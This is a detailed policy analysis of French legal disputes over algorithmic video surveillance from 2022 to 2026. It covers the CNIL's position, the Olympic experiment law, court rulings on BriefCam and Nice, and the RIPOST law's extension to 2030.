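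A further objection was that temporary security powers tend to last. The dossier cites the "black boxes" that French intelligence services use to analyse communications data, and emergency measures that later became ordinary law. It also cites research describing the Olympics as a chance for governments to pass laws they could not otherwise have passed. These precedents were reason to doubt the end date, though they could not show what Parliament would do.

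The bill gave the CNIL little power over the trial. Its opinion on the implementing decree would be advisory, and prefects, who represent the state in each department, would merely send it their decisions to use the software. *Amendement n° CL364* (Regol, Iordanoff and Lucas, 2023) proposed making the opinion on the decree binding by adding a single word to the bill. The Assemblée nationale rejected the amendment in March.

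Members also disagreed about Article 6, which updated the general rules on cameras. Critics said it weakened the CNIL's oversight by abolishing a report on the departmental commissions' work that the government was supposed to send to the CNIL. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, the reply in committee was that nobody had written this report since 2013. That is a reasonable defence, but it also supports the association's view that formal safeguards often do nothing.

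Renaissance Numérique (2023) accepted that the rules needed updating but regretted that Parliament had not examined whether the existing cameras were effective or worth their cost. In February 2022 the Cour des comptes had pointed out that nobody had evaluated the Paris police's camera plan. According to the association's dossier, the auditors estimated its cost at €433 million to €481 million, compared with the €225 million originally planned.

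### What Parliament enacted

Parliament adopted the bill in April 2023, and the law is dated 19 May. Article 7 of the bill became Article 10 of the law. It allows software to analyse images solely to secure sports, recreational or cultural events whose size or circumstances make them particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The law therefore extends well beyond the Olympics, to events such as concerts and football matches. It covers the venues, their surroundings, and the public transport and roads that serve them.

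A decree of 28 August 2023 lists the eight events the software may detect:

- abandoned objects;
- the presence or use of weapons;
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way;
- someone entering a forbidden or sensitive zone;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- excessive crowd density;
- a fire.

Under the bill, the experiment was to end on 30 June 2025, as Vie publique (2023) reported in March. Parliament brought the end date forward to 31 March 2025.

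The table compares the CNIL's 2022 conditions with the law.

| CNIL's condition in 2022 | Olympic law | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law for police detection | Article 10 authorises it | Yes |
| An explicit purpose | Security of particularly exposed events | Yes, though the category is broad |
| Precise uses | The law leaves the list of events to a decree | Yes, but Parliament did not choose the events |
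| Separate treatment of facial recognition | Bans facial recognition, biometric identification and the processing of biometric data | Yes |
| Public information about the software | Requires notice unless circumstances prevent it or it would defeat the purpose | Partly |
| Impact assessment | Requires one with the decree | Yes |
| As little spread as possible | Sets an end date and limits each authorisation to one month, renewable | Yes, for the trial |
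| Evidence that the software works | Authorises the trial first and requires an evaluation afterwards | No |
| Democratic debate | The government used the accelerated procedure | Partly |

The missing evidence of effectiveness matters most, because the CNIL had wanted it first, whereas Parliament authorised police uses to find out whether the cameras worked. A trial can provide that evidence, and the CNIL accepted this approach in its opinion on the bill. But the software could have been tested on actors or on recordings made with consent before it was used on the public, and the poor results at the Gare du Nord were a reason to do so.

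### The Constitutional Council's decision

Left-wing deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes before they take effect. The Council's *Liste des contributions extérieures* (2023) includes a joint submission, received on 19 April, from La Quadrature du Net, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a lawyers' union, a magistrates' union and the association CREIS-Terminal.

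On 17 May 2023 the Council upheld Article 10, with one reservation. Prefects must end an authorisation to use the software immediately once the conditions that justified it no longer hold, even if it has not yet expired.

The decision partly resolved the earlier argument about whether analysis changes the nature of video. The Council accepted that the software does not change how cameras collect images. But it found that systematic automated analysis considerably increases the number and precision of the details that can be extracted from those images, and so requires particular safeguards. AN2V could agree with the first point, but the second supports the CNIL's view that ordinary camera rules were not enough.

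The Council considered the safeguards sufficient, including the limits on purpose, the ban on biometric data and the requirement that humans remain in control of the software. It did not decide whether the software processes biometric data within the meaning of EU law, because it does not normally review statutes against EU law. The decision therefore left the association's main legal argument unresolved, although the law was now in force.

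### The charge against the CNIL

In the conclusion to its dossier, La Quadrature du Net accuses the CNIL of preferring to regulate by type of use and of "confining itself to a role of supporting companies". It says this deepens the CNIL's "disengagement" from state surveillance, a subject the CNIL must take up again to remain a guardian of civil liberties. The association criticizes the law itself more harshly in its later campaign text, *Against the empire of algorithmic video-surveillance*, which calls the experiment a "hypocritical maneuver designed to legalize, through small steps" a police infrastructure that was already widespread.

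The CNIL answers that the choice belongs to elected representatives. It also denies that support for operators replaces enforcement. In March 2023 it made augmented cameras one of its four inspection priorities for the year, and Vie publique describes a plan to help operators comply first and inspect them afterwards. That sequence is reasonable for a shop that misunderstands the rules, but less convincing for police forces and towns, which had been using the software for years.

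The association can point to how closely the law followed the July position, as the CNIL acknowledged. Five months after publishing that position, the CNIL said the government's bill went in the right direction. Ministers could then cite the data protection authority when deputies objected. The welcome from PERIFEM and ACN also suggests that companies expected the CNIL's work to lead to a usable legal framework. But AN2V feared a general ban, so not everyone in the industry read the draft as permission.

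The evidence against the charge is mostly about dates, and much of it comes from the association's own dossier. The government's crime prevention strategy for 2020 to 2024 already called for trials of automated image analysis. It proposed detecting unusual crowd movements, sudden cries, intrusions into forbidden areas and fires, and all but the cries appear in the 2023 decree. In 2020 the national research agency selected six projects for the Games, with up to €500,000 for each, and some of them were meant to detect abnormal behaviour in crowds. Jean-Michel Mis's parliamentary mission was pressing for a legal framework in 2021, before the CNIL published its draft. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) places the experiment in a state policy that began in 1995.

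The Senate is a weaker example of earlier pressure. According to the Sénat's *la proposition de loi relative à la reconnaissance biométrique dans l'espace public* (2023), the law committee unanimously adopted its report on 10 May 2022, four months after the CNIL's draft. The report recommended an experimental law on biometric recognition, which the CNIL's position did not cover, and required such recognition to be truly necessary, under human control and known to the public. The report is evidence that senators wanted to go further than the CNIL, but not that they would have done so without its draft.

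In a circular of 11 February 2022, issued during the consultation, the interior ministry told prefects to favour funding for better camera technology and said that towns could already use software to identify dangerous situations such as an intrusion or a fire. In July the CNIL contradicted this, saying that public authorities needed a specific law before they could use such software for policing. The ministry then had to abandon the policy, continue it illegally or go to Parliament. The CNIL therefore did help to bring about the Olympic law, but partly by rejecting the ministry's claim that no such law was needed.

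La Quadrature du Net had also told the CNIL that the software was illegal, so it can hardly blame the CNIL for saying the same. It has stronger grounds to complain that the CNIL then described a law it could accept and gave the bill a broadly favourable opinion. A hostile opinion would not have bound Parliament, and the government's earlier plans suggest that it would have gone ahead anyway. But the deputies who took the law to the Constitutional Council could have cited such an opinion.

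## Complaints, court rulings and wider legal use, 2022 to 2026

Two months after the CNIL published its position, La Quadrature du Net used it in a complaint against the interior ministry. From 24 May to 24 September 2022, the association had invited anyone living in France to let it complain to the CNIL on their behalf, as the 1978 data protection act allows, and 15,248 people did so. The complaint, *Plainte au titre de l'article 38 de la loi no 78-17*, concerned both ordinary street cameras and the software added to them.

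### The collective complaint

Towns usually run street cameras, so the association first had to show that the minister was responsible for them. It argued that he was a joint controller, someone who helps decide why and how personal data is processed. A town needs a permit from the prefect, who answers to the minister, and the permit sets the cameras' purposes, who may see the images and how long the town keeps them. The ministry also subsidises cameras through a crime prevention fund. According to a 2011 audit that the association cites, ministers had been telling prefects since 2008 to aim to triple the number of cameras.

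The argument based on permits is too broad, because it would make most authorities that issue permits share responsibility for whatever they permit. A prefect who checks a town's plan against the law has not obviously chosen to carry it out. The argument based on funding is stronger, at least for software, because the ministry steered subsidies towards it in its circular of February 2022.

The association complained that prefects copy a purpose from the Code of Internal Security into each permit without explaining why those streets need cameras. On software, it repeated its biometric argument in a single sentence and argued at greater length that there was no legal basis, quoting the CNIL's July position on what a camera permit covers. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a basis in law for any interference with private life, and on the CNIL's reading the software had none.

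La Quadrature du Net asked the CNIL to penalise the minister and order him to stop encouraging towns to install cameras and to have prefects re-examine the permits they had already granted. It also wanted the CNIL to check the systems in a list of towns and order prefects to withdraw unjustified permits. Granting these requests would have reopened camera permits across the country, going far beyond the dispute about software.

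### BriefCam and the interior ministry

The CNIL ordered an inspection of the ministry over BriefCam on 15 November 2023, the day after Disclose published its investigation. It sent the ministry questions in December and received answers in March 2024. In May, it visited the Paris judicial police and the gendarmerie's criminal intelligence service. The gendarmerie service had uninstalled its BriefCam equipment in March, so the inspectors could not examine it.

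The CNIL found investigators searching recorded footage for a vehicle, an object or a person who matched a description. It found no police or gendarmerie service analysing street images in real time for operational purposes, and no live facial recognition. It accepted the searches of recorded footage and said the software can, in its view, come under existing rules for programs that cross-reference evidence in criminal investigations. Only judicial police may use such programs, a magistrate must authorise each use, and the service must first send the CNIL a declaration of compliance and an impact assessment.

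This is consistent with the 2022 position, which left recorded footage aside, but it is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's treatment of live analysis. The 2012 decree that governs these programs did not expressly mention video analysis, and the CNIL asked the ministry to finish amending it to do so. The national police had at first considered a separate decree, until the ministry's lawyers concluded in January 2023 that the existing one was enough. For street cameras, the CNIL does not treat the law's silence on video analysis as permission. It could reply that investigators, unlike control-room staff, work under a magistrate's control. That reply is weakened by the CNIL's own view that investigators had probably not obtained a magistrate's authorisation for each case, because the ministry had not thought the decree applied.

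Several services sent their declarations late. The gendarmerie's intelligence service had used BriefCam since 2018 but did not declare it until October 2024. The Paris police had not declared two other programs, Axiom and Physical Analyzer, which investigators use to gather digital evidence.

BriefCam added facial recognition in an update that the ministry had not requested, and the gendarmerie service said it had used the function once, during the riots of summer 2023. The service played this down, saying that the function worked more like a search for similar appearance and even accepted a photograph of someone's back. The CNIL thought a ministry document suggested otherwise. The inspectors could not check the ministry's figure of one use on the equipment.

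On 15 November 2024 the CNIL issued a formal notice giving the ministry two months to send the missing declarations and assessments and to block facial recognition. It issued only a reminder of the law for the years of undeclared use. The ministry could face a penalty if it missed the deadline.

The CNIL was stricter with towns, sending formal notices to six of the eight it inspected. It found no facial recognition there either, but some towns were using software to detect illegal parking, wrong-way driving or gatherings, which the law did not allow. The CNIL accepted searches of recorded footage in response to a judicial request, if the search was necessary and the system secure. Municipal police may not start such searches themselves, because they have no power to conduct criminal investigations.

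In January 2025 La Quadrature du Net reported a court victory concerning the same software, BriefCam. The administrative court in Grenoble had ruled that the town of Moirans was using it illegally.

These disputes are about how authorities apply the Law Enforcement Directive. The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) said it knew of no complaint, ruling or formal opinion contesting how France had written the directive into national law.

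### Nice's school gates

The clearest court ruling came in a case that the association did not bring. Nice wanted software to analyse images from street cameras outside schools, detect vehicles parked illegally during school hours and alert the municipal police immediately. The CNIL inspected the city on 5 April 2023 and, in November 2024, ordered it to produce an impact assessment and request the CNIL's opinion. In its opinion of 15 May 2025, the CNIL concluded that current law did not permit the system.

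Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul this part of the opinion. It relied on the article of the Code of Internal Security that allows street cameras for purposes such as protecting public buildings and detecting traffic offences. It also argued that its software was not a "high-risk" system under the EU AI Act.

The Conseil d'État (2026) dismissed the application on 30 January 2026. It held that the article permits cameras but cannot, "in the absence of any express provision", authorise software that systematically analyses their images, and that no other French provision did so. The system's category under the AI Act made no difference, since a system can fall outside the high-risk class and still lack a basis in national law. The court's own summary, *Nice*, states more generally that the code's silence on algorithms cannot be read as authorising them.

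La Quadrature du Net had claimed since 2022 that towns were breaking existing law, and the highest administrative court has now agreed about this kind of use, without Parliament having to pass a ban first. The ruling supports the CNIL's position equally well, because the court found the use illegal for lack of a law authorising it, and Parliament can pass one.

The court did not address the main disagreement, which was over absolute necessity. Nice's software was designed to detect vehicles, and the court did not discuss biometric data or decide what would have to be proven to justify a future law.

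The wording of the ruling may also cause problems for the CNIL. Read literally, "systematic and automated analysis" of street camera images includes counting pedestrians for statistics, which the CNIL allows on existing cameras without a new law. The court had no reason to consider that exception because the case concerned police alerts, but an opponent of a town's counting software could now quote that wording.

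### Software that looks for shoplifters

The dispute also reached shops, which come under the GDPR. Veesion, a French company, sells them software that analyses customers' movements. La Quadrature du Net says in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both declared such programs illegal, but that shops keep installing them in large numbers. It tells customers to point out to the manager that the software is illegal and to complain to the CNIL.

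The CNIL's 2022 reasoning about the right to object leads to a similar result, because it would require a public text for such software. Shops have been able to install cameras against theft and assault since a 1995 law, according to the Assemblée nationale's report on the shop bill. That provision is in the same article of the code that Nice relied on, so the court's reasoning would probably apply to shops too, although the court ruled only on cameras in public streets.

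Paul Midy, the deputy who sponsored the bill, wants it to supply the missing law. The version that the Assemblée nationale adopted at first reading would allow an experiment until 31 December 2027, in which software could flag predetermined events that suggest a theft. Shops would have to inform the public beforehand, and the GDPR would still apply. The bill then stalled. In summer 2026 Midy tried to add its contents to a wider security law, but the joint committee of deputies and senators removed them, according to La Quadrature du Net. Veesion's customers therefore still had no specific law to rely on.

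### What the Olympic experiment found

A law did authorize augmented cameras in the street at large events, and it required an evaluation. The Assemblée nationale lists two evaluations, one by the Vigouroux committee and one by the deputies Martineau and Peu. The committee doubted that the software was effective or useful, and La Quadrature du Net cites the committee's criticism as a reason to stop using it.

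In July 2026, Socialist deputies wrote in *Sous-amendement n°1091* that car headlights had set off fire alerts and that the software had mistaken homeless people for abandoned objects (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026). Opponents chose these examples and gave no error rates. The second is still notable because the association had expected software to target people living in the street for standing still, but here it failed to recognise them as people.

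Vicot and colleagues also quote the deputies' evaluation, which found the software less useful where many staff were on the ground. They suspected that the government meant to save on police officers. Supporters could use the same finding to argue that the software would be more useful in an ordinary station, which lacks the unusually large security presence of the Paris Games.

A deputy who had held hearings on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games told the Assemblée nationale that preparations for Paris had been too rushed, and gave the software as one of two examples. The poor early results at the Gare du Nord make the complaint believable, and a longer trial could correct for the rush. That is a reason to test the software better, but it does not by itself justify using it in more places.

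### From 2025 to 2027, then to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment in a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The experiment's original end date, 31 March, had already passed. The ruling was procedural, so Parliament could try again in a more suitable bill. The law for the 2030 Winter Games extended the experiment to 2027.

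A second extension followed almost at once. The government's RIPOST bill, whose name is an acronym for "immediate responses" to public disorder, dealt mostly with matters such as illegal raves and dangerous driving. Its Article 19, which became Article 50 of the law, concerned cameras. The article's heading in the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) refers to "widening" the experiment.

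The Assemblée nationale's committee deleted the article, and the government proposed to restore it on the floor. The Socialists proposed keeping 2027 as the end date, quoting the CNIL's 2022 statement that automated analysis changes the nature of video, but the house rejected their proposal. Ciotti, Allegret-Pilot and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n°847*, defended the software as operationally useful and proposed the senators' version, but did not move their amendment.

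The text the Sénat adopted on 21 July 2026 extends the experiment to 31 December 2030. It keeps the single aim of preventing terrorism and serious harm to people, and leaves the 2023 ban on biometric data in place. The main change is that, besides events, the software may now analyse images from buildings and places open to the public, and their surroundings. These places must be particularly exposed to such risks, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, and the interior minister draws up the list of them.

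| Where the software runs | Length of an authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events and the transport and roads that serve them | One month, renewable |
| Listed places exposed because of exceptional circumstances | As long as the circumstances should last, up to three months, renewable |
| Listed places that are permanently exposed | As long as the permit for the cameras |
| Drones | As long as the authorisation for the drone |

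La Quadrature du Net describes the law's end date and the new places it covers accurately, but is imprecise about duration. It writes that authorities may authorise the software for up to three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, and warns that surveillance could become almost permanent. The three-month limit applies only to exceptional circumstances. The law sets no separate limit in months for permanently exposed places, which supports the association's warning more strongly than the rule it cites.

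The prefect must suspend an authorisation once the conditions for it no longer hold, much as the Constitutional Council required in 2023. This protects people around a concert hall, where the conditions end when the crowd leaves, but it offers little protection around a place the minister has listed as permanently exposed, because the conditions there are meant to last.

Parliament narrowed the article slightly. The senators' version, as reproduced by Ciotti and colleagues, expressly included public roads among the places the minister could list, and tied each place's listing to the length of the camera permit. The final text drops the reference to roads and adds the three-month limit.

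La Quadrature du Net fears that the list could extend to every town in France. The text sets no maximum number of places, though the minister would have to justify each one as particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. The association replies that authorities interpret such risks broadly, citing Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches. Choosing events that draw large crowds is not absurd, but these examples suggest that a crowd can be enough, without any specific threat.

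RIPOST also bears out the association's 2023 warning that the experiment would outlast its end date. Parliament first authorised the software for less than two years and has now allowed it, with an interruption, until more than seven years after the original law. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills as well as judging cases, raised a similar concern about police powers in general. In its *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), it observed that lawmakers introduce restrictions for exceptional reasons, then make them permanent or extend them in stages. It asked the government to review such powers together.

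The Constitutional Council ruled on the law on 14 August 2026, in decision 2026-915 DC. RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported that the Council upheld most of the text and struck down several provisions. The association's review of 9 September lists Article 50 among the measures that remained in the law.

### How the CNIL explains its two roles

The CNIL advises organisations on how to use cameras lawfully and also inspects them. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, described a balance between these two roles to the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the morning after deputies had debated the extension to 2027. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) covers augmented cameras in a chapter on "proactive" support and puts inspections and penalties in a separate chapter. This arrangement is poor evidence of how often the CNIL carries out inspections, though La Quadrature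 du Net could take it as confirmation of its complaint about the CNIL's priorities.

In its 2022 complaint, La Quadrature du Net said the CNIL was inspecting street cameras less and less. It cited 173 inspections in 2012, of which 14 led to a formal notice, warning or penalty, but gave no recent figure. In the CNIL's defence, its strategic plan for 2022 to 2024 made some uses of image analysis an inspection priority before Disclose's reporting, and it carried out separate inspections of the Olympic cameras.

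Nice is the best example of the CNIL's enforcement and advisory roles working together. An inspection led to an order, which led to a request for advice. The CNIL's advice was a refusal, which the city could not overturn. The process lasted from April 2023 to January 2026.
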